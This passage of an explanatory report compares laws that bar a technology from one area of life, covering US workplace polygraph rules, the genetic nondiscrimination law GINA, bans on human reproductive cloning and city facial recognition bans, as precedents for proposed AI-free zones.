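# Technologies barred from one area of life: polygraphs, genetic tests, human cloning and facial recognition, and what they suggest for AI-free zones

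## What it means to bar a technology from one area of life

Some laws bar a technology from one area of life and leave it lawful elsewhere. This report calls such a law an exclusion. US federal law does not stop police from giving a suspect a polygraph test, but it forbids a supermarket chain to screen its cashiers with one. A breeder may clone a bull, but a fertility clinic in Britain or Australia may not clone a child. People who call for AI-free zones, meaning areas of life from which a rule would keep artificial intelligence out, are asking for new exclusions. Their proposals can be compared with the record of four existing ones, which cover lie detectors in private employment, genetic information in jobs and insurance, cloning to produce children, and facial recognition by police.

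### The four cases

The polygraph, the best-known lie detector, records changes in a person's circulation, breathing and skin conductance while an examiner asks questions. The examiner then reads the charts for signs of deceit. The *Employee Polygraph Protection Act of 1988*, enacted by the US Congress that June, forbade most private employers to require, request or even suggest that job applicants or staff take such a test. It took effect six months later and leaves governments free to test their own employees.

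Genetic tests look for DNA variants linked to disease, sometimes long before symptoms appear. The early warning helps patients, but it could also give an employer or an insurer a reason to turn a healthy person away. Congress named that misuse in the findings of its *Genetic Information Nondiscrimination Act of 2008* (GINA), which bars health insurers and employers across the United States from discriminating on the basis of genetic information. The Congressional Research Service's *The Genetic Information Nondiscrimination Act of 2008 (GINA)* (2015) reports that the Act's sponsors called it the first civil rights act of the century. The Act does not cover life insurance, which legislatures elsewhere have treated quite differently.

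The most common form of cloning today is somatic cell nuclear transfer. Technicians remove the nucleus from an egg cell, put a donor animal's genes into the egg, and implant the resulting embryo in a surrogate mother, according to the US Food and Drug Administration's *Consumer FAQs* on animal cloning. In December 2001 the UK's *Human Reproductive Cloning Act 2001* made it a crime, with up to ten years in prison, to place in a woman an embryo created other than by fertilisation. Australia's parliament passed its own ban a year later. The maximum sentence there is 15 years, according to the Office of Parliamentary Counsel's 2022 compilation of the Prohibition of Human Cloning for Reproduction Act 2002.

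Facial recognition software measures a face in an image and looks for a match in a database. Police may search the database with a photograph after a crime, or they may scan passers-by against a watch list in real time, which is called live facial recognition. In May 2019 San Francisco became the first US city to bar its police and other departments from using the technology (Los Angeles Times, *San Francisco bans city use of facial recognition technology tools*, 2019). The Security Industry Association, a trade group, counted 13 states and 23 localities with laws on the subject in its *Guide to State and Local Laws on Facial Recognition Technology* (2025), though many of them regulate police use without forbidding it. The European Union has restricted live scanning by police since February 2025.

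### The five parts of an exclusion

An exclusion has five parts: the technology, the forbidden use, who must comply, where it applies and how long it lasts. Here is one law from each case, broken into these parts.

| Law | Technology | Forbidden use | Persons bound | Territory | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US polygraph Act (1988) | Lie detectors | Testing staff and job applicants | Private employers, with exemptions | United States | No end date |
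| GINA (2008) | Genetic information | Discriminating in health cover and jobs | Health insurers and employers | United States | No end date |
| Australian cloning Act (2002) | Human embryo clones | Placing a clone in a human or animal body | Any person | Australia | No end date, but a review every seven years |
| San Francisco ordinance (2019) | Facial recognition | Obtaining, keeping, accessing or using it | City departments | San Francisco, except federally regulated facilities at the airport and port | No end date |

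Drafters have several ways to fill in the first column. The polygraph Act covers four named instruments and "any other similar device", but only when someone uses the device to give an opinion on a person's honesty. A hospital monitor that tracks heartbeat and breathing is therefore not a lie detector under the Act, however much it resembles one. GINA covers information but not the testing machines. The San Francisco Board of Supervisors' *Acquisition of Surveillance Technology* (2019) covers both the facial recognition software and any information that comes out of it.

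A ban can define its "area of life" by the use it forbids or by the people it binds. San Francisco's ban on facial recognition does so almost entirely by the people it binds. City departments may not use the technology for any purpose, while shops, landlords and private citizens on the same street may, as Biometric Update noted in *San Francisco passes ban on police and city use of public facial biometrics* at the time of the vote.

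Exemptions narrow an exclusion further. An exemption is a user, purpose or situation that the text of the exclusion leaves free. The U.S. Code contains several for polygraphs. For instance, an employer investigating a theft may ask an employee to take the test if the employee had access to the missing property, the employer reasonably suspects that employee, and the employer sets out the grounds in writing beforehand. An employer who meets these conditions needs nobody's permission to ask.

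### Arrangements that resemble an exclusion

A total ban forbids everyone from using a technology anywhere. Congress would have enacted one if it had outlawed the polygraph for police forces and spy agencies as well as for shops. A licensing scheme is looser than a total ban or an exclusion, since an official body can approve the technology's use. San Francisco's supervisors put an exclusion and a licensing scheme into the same ordinance. Departments that want licence-plate readers, gunshot detectors or most other surveillance tools must first get the Board's approval for a written policy, but they cannot get approval for facial recognition. Some press reports confused the two rules, and Biometric Update described the plate readers as banned too. Voters have since loosened the licensing rules. Under the San Francisco Administrative Code as amended in March 2024, the police may start using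 a new tool and submit the policy within a year.

A consent rule lets people decide whether a technology is used on them. In Montana, a government agency that verifies people's identity by their faces needs prior written consent and must also offer its services without the face check, according to the Montana Code Annotated (2023). Under the polygraph Act, by contrast, an applicant cannot sign away the protection to get a job, and a waiver is valid only as part of a written settlement of a pending complaint or lawsuit.

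A moratorium is an exclusion or a ban that lawmakers intend to be temporary while they wait for evidence or further law. California's bar on facial recognition in police body cameras was a moratorium, and the Reason Foundation's *Our privacy laws need upgrades to address the spread of facial recognition tools* lists it among the restrictions that have lapsed.

A technology can also be absent from an area of life because people don't use it there, and this is easy to mistake for a ban. No US rule keeps meat from cloned cattle out of supermarkets, and the FDA has no safety concerns about it and requires no label. But the agency thought shoppers were highly unlikely to see any soon, because breeders use clones as elite breeding stock and sell the offspring for food.

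### Two laws that test the definition

Cloning is hard to classify because the answer depends on how one describes the technology. If the technology is "human reproductive cloning", Australia has a total ban, since nobody there may do it for any reason. If it is nuclear transfer, Australia has an exclusion. The *Prohibition of Human Cloning for Reproduction Act 2002* makes it a crime to place a human embryo clone in a body, but its definition of "animal" leaves humans out, so the offence does not cover cloning cattle. Laboratory work on human embryos falls between the two, since the Act's 2017 compilation lists creating a human embryo by means other than fertilisation among practices that are prohibited "unless authorised by a licence".

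It is better to describe a technology by the procedure it involves and then ask whether that procedure is lawful anywhere else. By this test, the ban on human cloning counts as an exclusion. But a broad enough description would turn every total ban into an exclusion. A ban on nerve gas, for example, would become an exclusion of organic chemistry from warfare. The lawful use elsewhere must therefore be a real practice of the same technique. Nuclear transfer, the technique used in cloning, meets this condition. The FDA names a dozen countries that have worked on agricultural cloning, including Australia and the United Kingdom.

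Montana's law on facial recognition is hard to classify for a different reason. The section headed *Prohibition of facial recognition technology* in the Montana Code Annotated (2023) bars state and local agencies and the police from using it, "except as provided" in other sections. Another section, reproduced by FindLaw (2024), lets police run a face search to investigate a serious crime if they get a warrant beforehand or, in an emergency, within 24 hours of the search. Despite the heading, this looks like a licensing scheme in which a judge approves searches.

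How much the warrant requirement excludes depends on how often judges would refuse a warrant. Laperruque (2025), in *Status of State Laws on Facial Recognition Surveillance*, supports warrant rules but expects them to hinder ordinary detective work very little. Police mostly want to identify a person whom a photograph shows committing a crime, and the photograph supplies the probable cause needed for a warrant. In his view, the rule restricts other uses, such as cataloguing the people at a protest. Montana has therefore excluded the technology from the investigation of minor offences, for which the law offers no warrant, but not from routine searches in serious cases.

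Montana has also excluded live scanning. A section separate from its warrant rule, *Prohibition of continuous facial surveillance* in the Montana Code Annotated (2025), forbids agencies and police to use real-time recognition at all and contains no warrant procedure. The Reason Foundation credits the warrant rule with effectively prohibiting this use, but the separate section does so more directly. A single statute can therefore hold both an exclusion and a licensing scheme for the same software. They differ in whether anyone has the power to grant permission in the ordinary case.

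### Who makes these rules, and who enforces them

Under the US Constitution's Supremacy Clause, federal law overrides conflicting state law, whether Congress says so expressly or only implies it, as the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Preemption* (2023) explains. Congress can also set a minimum standard and let others go further. It did this with polygraphs, leaving in force any state law, local law or union agreement that restricts lie detectors more tightly.

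Cities are the lowest tier of government. Lucas, writing from the experience of Kansas City, calls them "fundamentally creatures of state law", and courts still start by assuming that a city has only the powers its state has granted. Many states have granted their cities some "home rule" over local affairs, but a state legislature can often override a city ordinance. A city's exclusion can therefore be undone or weakened by the city, the state or the federal government, and sometimes by a ballot measure. The British and Australian cloning laws are Acts of national parliaments, which have no higher tier of government above them.

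Most laws stay in force until a majority votes to repeal them, but a law with a sunset clause ends on a set date unless lawmakers renew it. California's body-camera law ended this way in January 2023, and Laperruque reported that two years later the legislature had neither re-enacted nor replaced it. Australia's seven-year review is milder, since the cloning Act stays in force whatever the review finds.

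Somebody also has to enforce the rule. *Limiting a Private Right of Action in Federal Data Security and Privacy Legislation*, from Harvard's Belfer Center, describes Congress's options as individuals, state attorneys general, federal agencies or some mix of them. A private right of action lets an injured person sue without waiting for an agency. Under the polygraph Act, a rejected applicant has three years to sue for the job and lost wages, and the Secretary of Labor can separately go to court or impose a fine of up to $10,000. San Francisco's 2019 ordinance at first allowed any person to sue the city. Six months later, the San Francisco Board of Supervisors' *Acquisition, Retention, and Use of Surveillance Technology* (2019) limited the right to people affected by a violation, and to violations that the department fails to correct within 30 days of a notice. Britain and Australia left their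 cloning offences to criminal prosecutors.

### Four measures of lasting

To say that an exclusion "lasted" can mean at least four things, and they need not go together.

Legal survival means that the rule is still in force, even if it has moved to a different statute. Britain's cloning Act of 2001 has ceased to have effect, but only because Parliament replaced its prohibition with one in broader legislation on embryos. Scope is how many users and uses the rule covers, compared with when it was adopted. San Francisco's ban has been in force since 2019, but its scope has shrunk slightly because departments may now keep a device on which the manufacturer has installed facial recognition, so long as they cannot delete the function and do not use it.

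Compliance is whether those bound by the rule obey it. Statutes don't show this, and violators have reason to hide it, so the evidence tends to come from lawsuits, audits, leaks and records the law itself requires. San Francisco's departments, for example, must log any facial recognition results they receive without requesting them.

Causal effect is how much less people use the technology than they would have without the rule. It is the hardest of the four to establish, because nobody can observe what would have happened without the rule. Researchers can compare similar places with and without one, or the years before and after, but in both cases other factors may explain the difference. A rule can have full compliance and no causal effect if nobody wanted to use the technology anyway.

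People can also get around a bar through workarounds and substitutes. In a workaround, someone gets the benefit of the barred technology without openly breaking the rule, for instance by asking someone the rule doesn't bind to use it. A substitute is a different tool, outside the rule's wording, that does the same job. A rule may greatly reduce use of the barred technology, yet a substitute can still defeat the lawmakers' purpose.

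Suppose a town council forbids its 20 schools to take fingerprints for any purpose. Ten years later the rule is still in the town code, but the council exempted the 12 secondary schools in the third year, so it now covers only the eight primary schools. Four of those eight scan fingerprints in the lunch queue anyway, and nobody has complained. The next town never had a rule, and four of its eight primary schools also scan fingerprints. The other four switched to swipe cards because they were cheaper. If the two towns are otherwise alike, the rule has had no effect on the primary schools it still covers, because the four that obey it would have used cards without the rule. A rule can also keep having an effect after it is repealed. If the council had repealed the rule after every school had scrapped its scanners and signed a long contract for cards, fingerprinting might have stayed rare for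 years.

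## Lie detectors in private employment

### What a polygraph records

The polygraph has barely changed since the mid-1920s, according to *Polygraph Protection Act of 1987* (1988), the Senate Committee on Labor and Human Resources' report on the Senate version of the bill that became the 1988 Act. An examiner wraps a cuff around the person's upper arm to track blood pressure and fastens two tubes around the chest to track breathing. Electrodes on two fingers measure how well the skin conducts electricity, which changes with sweat. Pens record all of this on one chart while the examiner asks questions.

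Few people dispute that polygraphs measure bodily responses accurately, but no known response occurs only when people lie. Anger, fear, shame and surprise can produce the same changes, so an honest cashier who is afraid of losing her job may have the same chart as a thief. The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003), a review by an arm of the US National Academies, reached the same conclusion. It also cited evidence that some truthful people, including members of stigmatised groups and people whom others already think guilty, may show the reactions examiners expect of liars.

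Examiners try to get around the problem by comparing a person's reactions to different questions. In the relevant-irrelevant technique, the examiner mixes relevant questions ("Have you ever stolen from an employer?") with neutral ones ("Is today Tuesday?") and takes a stronger reaction to the relevant questions as a sign of lying. But an honest person may well react more strongly to an accusation than to a question about the weekday. The control question technique replaces the neutral questions with vague ones about misdeeds that almost everybody has committed. The theory is that an innocent person will worry more about these, while a thief will worry more about the questions on the theft. Criminal investigators mostly used control questions, but employers screening job applicants mostly used the relevant-irrelevant technique, for which there was far less evidence.

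The polygraph can also draw confessions from people who believe it works. One noted examiner called it "the best confession-getter since the cattle-prod", and many examiners offered the confessions they obtained as proof that the test was valid. But the National Research Council found no evidence that people confess more readily to a real polygraph than to an inert machine they believe is real.

### Two million tests a year

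By early 1988 examiners were giving more than two million polygraph tests a year in the United States, most of them to screen workers in private firms. The Senate committee's data suggested that about 70% of the tests were on job applicants, 15% were random checks on existing staff, and 15% concerned a specific incident such as a theft. F. Lee Bailey, a lawyer and well-known advocate of the polygraph, told the committee that a proper examination would take several hours. He would not call the typical workplace session, often no more than 15 minutes long, a polygraph test.

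Congress already had a scientific assessment of the polygraph, which its Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) produced in 1983 after the Reagan administration proposed testing far more government staff. OTA's *Conclusions* rest on ten field studies of real criminal investigations and fourteen simulations, all of which used control questions. In the field studies, examiners correctly identified an average of 86% of the guilty and 76% of the innocent, though the figure for the innocent ranged from 12.5% to 94% between studies. In the simulations, the averages were 64% and 58%. OTA counted inconclusive results as errors, which lowers these figures. It judged that the test performed better than chance in investigations of specific crimes, with error rates that "could be considered significant". It found almost no research on screening applicants and staff, and therefore no scientific support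 for it.

OTA also showed why screening would flag many innocent people even with a much more accurate test. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 people are guilty and that the test is right 95% of the time. It will catch about 47 of the 50 but also flag about 47 of the 950 innocent people, so half of those who fail are innocent. If the test is right 90% of the time, about two innocent people fail for every guilty one. And if only one person in the 1,000 is guilty, a test that is right 95% of the time flags about 50 innocent people along with the guilty one.

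The committee noted that estimates of how many honest workers this had harmed varied widely. One witness estimated that examiners wrongly labelled at least 400,000 people deceptive each year. The committee thought the bill would probably keep 100,000 to 300,000 people from wrongly losing job opportunities.

State legislatures had acted first. Twelve states and the District of Columbia forbade most private employers to require or request a test, and ten other states let employers request a test but not require one. Nine had no law, and the rest licensed examiners or regulated how they worked. Testing grew anyway, partly because employers found workarounds. One man who applied for a sales job in Maryland, where employers could not require a test, declined to take one. The company told him it would assign him to a store in Virginia, where he would have to take one. He then took the test in Maryland,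 from a Virginia examiner. The company proudly told the committee that it had never been found in violation of Maryland law.

Employers had two main arguments for testing. One was that it deterred theft, which *Polygraph Testing* (McCallion, 1987), a briefing for Congress, lists among their reasons along with screening out drug users. The other was that a test let innocent workers clear their names. The Senate committee called both arguments plausible, but it saw no evidence that firms lost more to dishonest staff in states with a total ban than in states where testing was common. This comparison is limited, because the states may have differed in other ways and some of the bans were not fully effective. Still, retailers had good reason to produce figures showing a benefit, and the committee received none.

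The final disagreement was more about who should regulate the polygraph than about the machine itself. Senator Dan Quayle wrote that he had no faith in the polygraph and agreed that it led to many unfair decisions, yet he opposed the bill as a federal intrusion into hiring. He also saw a double standard in treating the polygraph as unreliable for shops and warehouses while leaving defence contractors subject to it. Trade associations for banks, grocers, restaurants and large retailers supported the Senate bill, which let employers go on testing after a specific loss. The House had passed its own version by 254 votes to 158, and the Senate passed its bill by 69 to 27 in March 1988. The CIA's *Senate Passage of Polygraph Legislation* (1988), an internal memorandum, stated that these margins would survive a presidential veto.

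### What the Act forbids

The Act forbids employers to ask for a lie detector test, to use or ask about the results of one that somebody else gave, or to punish a worker who refuses one or complains to the authorities. These rules cover "virtually all employers" outside government, according to the Code of Federal Regulations' *Subpart A—General*, the Labor Department's detailed rules under the Act.

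The rules also prohibit bluffing. An employer may not connect a worker to a machine it doesn't intend to read, leave a polygraph in the room during an interview, or even hint that it might use one. Much of the polygraph's power comes from fear, so a ban on real tests alone would have left employers with much of what they wanted.

The Act's definition of a lie detector names the polygraph and the voice stress analyser but is open-ended, because the Senate committee wanted it to cover devices that companies might invent and market later. The definition does not cover medical tests for drugs or alcohol, handwriting analysis, or written or oral "honesty" tests.

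The definition of a lie detector covers more than polygraphs, but private employers who qualify for an exemption may use only a polygraph. Voice analysis and every newer lie-detection device remain illegal for them.

### Who may still test

The largest exemption is for governments. Federal, state and local bodies may test their own employees with any lie detector. The committee exempted them mainly because the Constitution already protects public employees, and cited a 1987 decision in which the Texas Supreme Court found that a state agency's polygraph testing violated privacy rights. The federal government may also test the staff of certain contractors in defence, nuclear weapons and intelligence work, but the contractors may not do so themselves.

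*Subpart B—Exemptions* of the Code of Federal Regulations sets out three exemptions for private firms. Under one, companies that provide armoured cars, alarms or guards may test job applicants if these services bring in at least half of their revenue. The job must also involve protecting money, trade secrets or something important to public safety. A guard company may therefore test an applicant for a post at a nuclear power plant but ordinarily not for one at a supermarket. The Labor Department interprets "important to public safety" broadly, and its list includes public libraries and large shopping malls. It also lets firms test prospective office staff who could cause a security breach, such as a billing clerk who would review alarm designs.

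Companies that make, distribute or dispense controlled drugs may test applicants who would have direct access to the drugs. They may also test current staff when investigating a theft or planned theft of the drugs. Unlike other employers, they need not suspect a particular person or give written reasons. If someone steals a container of Valium from a drugstore, for example, the owner may ask every employee who had access to it to take a test. The exemption does not cover thefts of other goods, such as cosmetics.

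The third exemption is open to any private employer investigating a specific loss. It has the most conditions, which are easiest to understand through a case.

### A theft from a warehouse

Suppose an electronics distributor finds 60 laptops missing at its March stock count. The company cannot yet ask anyone to take a polygraph test. Under the regulations, even an unusually large shortage is not enough, because it might come from bad record-keeping or accidents, and the company would be testing people without knowing whether a theft had happened.

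The manager then finds that a pallet of 24 laptops left the building on Tuesday 3 March on a dispatch note for an order that does not exist, which is a specific and deliberate act. About 20 people had access to the pallet, including a clerk who never touches the stock but could have altered the records. The company still may not test all 20, because access alone does not make a person a suspect. But the door log shows that Ms Hall, a forklift driver, unlocked the laptop cage more than an hour before her shift, and a colleague saw her loading a van. The regulations treat similar facts, an employee opening a safe an hour and a half early, as possible grounds for reasonable suspicion. If the manager had asked Ms Hall to come in early and open the cage, the log would not be evidence against her.

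Before going further, the company must check state law and any union contract, because the Act leaves stricter rules in force. If the state bans all private testing, the company cannot give the test.

Otherwise the company writes Ms Hall a statement that identifies the stolen pallet, describes her access to it and explains in detail why the company suspects her. It is not enough to say that laptops went missing and she had a key. The statement need not name the colleague who saw her. A manager with authority to bind the company signs it, and Ms Hall signs to confirm the date and time she received it. She must have it at least 48 hours before the test, not counting weekends and holidays. If she receives it at ten on Friday morning, the test cannot begin before ten on Tuesday.

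Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Subpart C—Restrictions on Polygraph Usage Under Exemptions*, she must also receive notice of where and when the test will take place, how the machine works, and whether anyone will watch through a camera or two-way mirror. She must also receive notice that she may refuse and that she may consult a lawyer or union representative before each phase. The company has to provide a private place nearby for that conversation.

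The examiner must hold a state licence if the state requires one, must carry a bond or insurance of at least $50,000, and may test no more than five people that day. Ms Hall sees every question in writing beforehand, and none may concern her religion, politics, sex life, views on race or union activities. She cannot be tested if a doctor states that a medical condition could distort the readings, and she can stop the test at any time. The session, from the explanation of the machine to the review of the results, must last at least 90 minutes, six times as long as many of the examinations Bailey had dismissed.

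If the examiner concludes that the employee lied, the company must interview her again and give her the written conclusion, the questions and copies of the complete charts. It may not dismiss her because of the charts, or for refusing a test, unless it has additional evidence. The evidence of access and suspicion that the company needed to request the test counts as additional evidence, as does anything she admits during the session. An employer that has met the conditions for a test therefore already has the evidence the Act requires for a dismissal. In practice, the Act protects employees through the work it requires of employers before a test.

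The company keeps the papers for three years. It may tell the police about an admission of crime, but it needs a court order or written permission from the person tested to give them the charts. If the company misses a required step, it loses the exemption and the test was illegal.

Reporting the theft to the police would have been simpler. Officers could then decide to test Ms Hall themselves. The company is allowed to release her from her shift or lend them a room, but not to pay for the test or learn the result.

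### Government testing and the problem of the rare spy

The exemption for governments has left a large area of employment where polygraphs can be used. In 2003, according to the National Research Council, the great majority of US police departments used polygraph tests in hiring, so the constitutional protections on which the Senate committee relied had not kept the test out of public employment. The regulations in force in August 2026 still allow such testing.

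Intelligence agencies' use of the polygraph does not depend entirely on its accuracy. The National Security Agency told OTA that it valued what people disclosed before and after the test more than the verdict on whether they were lying. The National Research Council accepted that the tests probably help to deter violations and draw out admissions, but attributed this to people's beliefs about the machine. It objected to relying on the results to find spies and supported its objection with a calculation.

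The Council's example has 10,000 government employees, 10 of them spies, taking a test with an accuracy index of 0.90, where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The Council considered this accuracy higher than the research gave reason to expect. The examiner must choose how suspicious a chart has to look before a person fails, and the Council worked through two choices.

If the examiner sets the threshold low enough to catch 80% of the spies, eight of the ten fail. But about 16% of the 9,990 loyal employees, or 1,598 people, fail too, so only about one in 200 of the 1,606 people who fail is a spy. Investigators would have to look into all of them to find the eight, and would still miss the two spies who passed.

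Suppose instead that the examiner sets the threshold high to protect the innocent. Then only 39 loyal employees fail, or about 0.4%, but eight of the ten spies pass and keep their access to secrets.

| | Spies who fail | Spies who pass | Loyal staff who fail | Loyal staff who pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low threshold | 8 | 2 | 1,598 | 8,392 |
| High threshold | 2 | 8 | 39 | 9,951 |

With the high threshold, the test classifies more than 99.5% of the employees correctly, but an agency that tested nobody and declared everyone loyal would be right about 99.9% of them. When the people an agency is looking for are this rare, overall accuracy is almost useless for judging whether the test finds them.

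The Council concluded that polygraph screening was not accurate enough for federal agencies to rely on. It recommended that if agencies used the test at all, a failed result should lead only to further investigation and never directly to action against an employee. The Department of Energy, whose nuclear laboratories were the focus of the review, continued screening but later cut its programme from more than 20,000 employees to between 2,000 and 2,500 in 2006–2007, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Polygraph Use by the Department of Energy*.

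The calculation applies only partly to private employers. Thieves are more common in shops than spies are in laboratories, so fewer honest workers would fail the test for each guilty worker who failed. OTA's example, in which one person in 20 is guilty, is closer to these employers' situation, but half of those who failed in that example were innocent.

### How the Act has held

The Act has been in force since December 1988, and its scope for private employers has hardly changed. The three private exemptions in the 2026 regulations are the ones Congress wrote in 1988. In 1996 Congress extended similar protections to its own staff, whom the original Act had left out, through regulations in the Office of Compliance's *Application of Rights and Protections of the Employee Polygraph Protection Act* (1996). The list of intelligence agencies whose staff and contractors the government may test has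 also grown. In the United States Code's *Employee Polygraph Protection Act*, it includes the National Imagery and Mapping Agency, which did not exist in 1988. The maximum fine has risen with inflation from $10,000 to $26,262, according to the Department of Labor.

Compliance is much harder to judge. Employers and examiners who use the exemptions must keep records of their tests for three years, but the Department of Labor's *Employment Law Guide* states that the Act has no reporting requirements, so nobody receives a running count even of the lawful tests. The department's table of enforcement figures, *All Acts*, combines cases under all the laws its Wage and Hour Division enforces. The division concluded 16,924 such cases in fiscal year 2025, about half as many as in 2013, but the total does not show how many concerned lie detectors.

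Violations still happen. In 2019 the Department of Labor announced a $15,000 penalty against a medical clinic in Phoenix, Arizona, that had asked five employees to take polygraph tests after repeated cash shortages. Unlike the warehouse company in the example, the clinic had no specific incident that met the exemption and no reasonable suspicion of any particular employee. A chain of shops might accept a penalty of $3,000 per employee as a business expense, though employees can also sue for lost wages and reinstatement.

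The Act probably caused a large drop in testing, but the evidence is indirect. Before 1988, about 85% of tests were random checks or tests of job applicants, and the Act outlawed nearly all of these outside guard and drug companies. It also stopped employers from getting around state bans, such as by sending a Maryland applicant to Virginia for a test. Some of the decline might have happened anyway, as employers learned of the scientific criticism or found cheaper methods. Because the Act applied everywhere at once, no state without a ban was left for comparison.

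### Tests that took the polygraph's place

Written integrity tests, the simplest substitute for the polygraph, were on sale before the Act passed. Applicants answer questions about their attitudes to theft and honesty, and their answers are scored. The Senate committee chose not to restrict these tests because it had heard few complaints about them and seen little evidence of abuse. Quayle found this odd, and said the sponsors could have found enough complaints if they had looked. The regulations excluded "honesty" tests, "machine-scored or otherwise", from the definition of a lie detector.

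If the Act was meant to spare people from being strapped to a machine and interrogated, it has succeeded even where employers switched to paper questionnaires. But Congress also wanted to stop employers from rejecting honest people on the basis of unreliable tests. OTA's arithmetic applies to questionnaires as much as to polygraphs, because any imperfect test for an uncommon fault will fail many people who do not have it.

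The regulations cover any system that uses voice stress analysis, even if it gives no opinion on anyone's honesty. Eye-tracking systems, which look for signs of deceit in a person's eyes, are not on the list of devices, but they would count as lie detectors if an employer used them to judge honesty, because the definition includes similar devices. An employer who may lawfully polygraph a suspected thief could not use an eye-tracker instead. There was no scientific case for the switch in 2003 either, when the National Research Council found that no alternative had been shown to outperform the polygraph.

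Video interviews analysed by software are a harder case. They combine an interview, which employers may hold freely, with automatic readings of a person's face, which the European Union now largely forbids at work when the purpose is to infer emotions. In January 2021 Brendan Baker of Massachusetts applied to the pharmacy chain CVS for a supply chain job. He recorded answers to set questions, one of them about integrity, through the company HireVue, and did not get the job. He sued in 2023 under the state's own lie detector law. His complaint, as HR Dive (2024) described it, alleged that software from another company, Affectiva, had tracked expressions such as smiles, contempt and smirks, and that the system then gave each candidate an "employability score", which took into account the person's "innate sense of integrity and honor". Baker said in his *Second Amended Complaint* that he would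 not have taken part if he had known that the interview was a lie detector test.

The federal definition of a lie detector could be read to include or exclude software that analyzes a person's face and rates their integrity. Such software looks like a "similar device" that gives an opinion on honesty. But the federal regulations exclude oral honesty tests scored by machine, and an employer could argue that a recorded interview is one. The outcome would depend largely on whether the score came from what the applicant said or from how their face moved, which applicants can rarely find out.

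Baker's case left the question open. He had also complained that CVS's application form lacked a notice, required by Massachusetts law, that employers may not use lie detector tests. In February 2024 Judge Patti Saris denied CVS's motion to dismiss that claim (New England Biz Law Update, 2024). Baker settled his individual claims in July, according to *Man, CVS Settle Claims Employment Interview Included Undisclosed AI Lie Detector* (Mealey's, 2024). The notice of settlement did not disclose any payment or change in how CVS hires.

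The ruling on the notice had more effect than the argument about the software. Nobody had tried to enforce the notice requirement for nearly 40 years, according to the law firm Jones Day's briefing *Lie Detector Notice Requirement Spawns Suits in Massachusetts* (2024). In April 2023 a plaintiffs' firm brought proposed class actions against the retailers CVS and TJX, but withdrew the one against TJX within weeks. Barclay Damon's *Massachusetts Employers Required to Provide Job Applicants Notice* reports that more suits followed Saris's decision. The law sets damages of at least $500 for each violation, and an applicant who sues over the notice does not have to show that the employer used a lie detector.

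## Genetic information in jobs and health insurance

When Congress outlawed most workplace polygraphs in 1988, examiners were giving about two million tests a year. When it passed the Genetic Information Nondiscrimination Act (GINA) twenty years later, nobody could show that employers or health insurers often used genetic tests against people. Congress acted mainly to prevent a practice that many people expected and to reassure patients who already feared it.

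### A law against something rare

The campaign for the Act took 13 years. Representative Louise Slaughter of New York introduced a bill against genetic discrimination in health insurance in 1995. The Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA) of 1996 was the first federal law to address the subject, according to the American Medical Association's web page *Genetic Information Nondiscrimination Act (GINA)*. In February 2000 President Clinton barred federal agencies from using genetic information in decisions about their staff. The Senate passed broader bills in 2003 and 2005 with no votes against, but the House did not take them up. Business groups argued that such a law would invite lawsuits over a problem that barely existed.

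In 2008 GINA passed the Senate 95 to 0 and the House 414 to 1, far wider margins than the polygraph Act had won. This was probably partly because the polygraph Act closed down an existing trade, while hardly any company was known to be testing its workers' genes. GINA did require employers to stop asking about family history, which was much more common.

The campaign's best-known case concerned the Burlington Northern Santa Fe railway. In March 2000 the company began testing the blood of workers who had reported carpal tunnel syndrome, a painful condition of the hand and wrist, as a work injury. The company was looking for a rare inherited disorder that can cause the same symptoms, and it did not tell the workers about the genetic test. Janice Avary, whose husband Gary was one of the workers, found out. Gary refused to give blood and said that the company then began disciplinary proceedings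 against him, according to BLET, the locomotive engineers' union.

In February 2001 the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that handles complaints of discrimination at work, asked a court to stop the tests. EEOC (2001) called this its first court action against genetic testing. The railway suspended the programme within days and settled the following year for up to $2.2 million, to be shared among 36 workers.

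The case is weaker evidence of genetic discrimination than its fame suggests. The workers had all already reported injuries, so the railway was not using genes to predict who would fall ill. The EEOC (2002) said it had not found that the company used the tests to screen out employees, and the railway denied breaking any law. The agency brought the case under the Americans with Disabilities Act of 1990 (ADA), so workers had some protection before GINA, but the railway settled and no court decided how far that protection went.

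Other accounts were harder to check. One campaign group claimed to know of hundreds of cases. In one reported case, a social worker lost her job within a week of disclosing that Huntington's disease had killed her mother and that she had an even chance of getting it herself. *Cases of Genetic Discrimination*, a page from the US National Human Genome Research Institute, repeats some of these stories but cites a 2003 journal article's warning that researchers had rarely checked them against the employer's or insurer's own reasons. The Australian Law Reform Commission's *Evidence of genetic discrimination overseas* was less sceptical and described a relatively long history of American employers using genetic information.

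Congress could cite one court decision, a 1998 ruling for employees of the Lawrence Berkeley Laboratory over genetic screening before employment. The Act's findings rely more on older abuses by governments. In 1907 Indiana passed the first law for sterilising people with supposed genetic defects, and in the early 1970s states began requiring African Americans to be screened for sickle cell anaemia.

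In its findings, Congress also gave a reason to act that would apply even if no employer had ever intended to discriminate. People who think they could lose a job or health cover because of a genetic test may refuse it, and may stay out of medical research too. Congress wanted to "allay their concerns about the potential for discrimination" so that people would use genetic medicine.

### What insurers and employers may not do

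GINA's definition of genetic information covers much more than a person's own DNA test results. It includes tests on relatives and any disease that has appeared in them, out to fourth-degree relatives such as a great-great-grandparent. It also includes a person's request for genetic counselling, participation in research that includes genetic services, and tests on a fetus or embryo. Family history had to be included because it can reveal genetic risk without a test. Otherwise, an employer who may not test for the Huntington's gene could ask what an applicant's mother died of.

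A health insurer may not use genetic information to decide who gets cover or what they pay. It may not ask a customer to take a genetic test, or collect genetic information before the customer enrols. But an insurer deciding whether to pay for a treatment may look at a test result, so long as it asks for the minimum it needs. It may also invite customers to take a test for research if refusing has no effect on their cover. The federal government can fine insurers $100 a day for each person affected.

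GINA bars employers from using genetic information to decide whom to hire, fire or promote, or how much to pay them. It also bars them from requesting, requiring or buying the information, even if they never use it. The polygraph Act similarly bans asking for a test as well as acting on the result. A ban on asking makes violations easier to prove, because an applicant can see a question on a form but seldom knows why a company rejected her.

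The ban on acquiring the information has six exceptions:

- An employer asks for family history inadvertently.
- The employer offers health services, such as a wellness programme, that staff join voluntarily.
- An employee needs to document a relative's illness to take family leave.
- The family history appears in a newspaper, book or other public document that the employer buys.
- The employer monitors how toxic substances at work affect employees' genes, under strict conditions.
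- A forensic laboratory keeps its own staff's DNA profiles to detect contaminated samples.

An employer who gets information through one of these routes still may not use it against the employee and must keep it in a separate confidential file.

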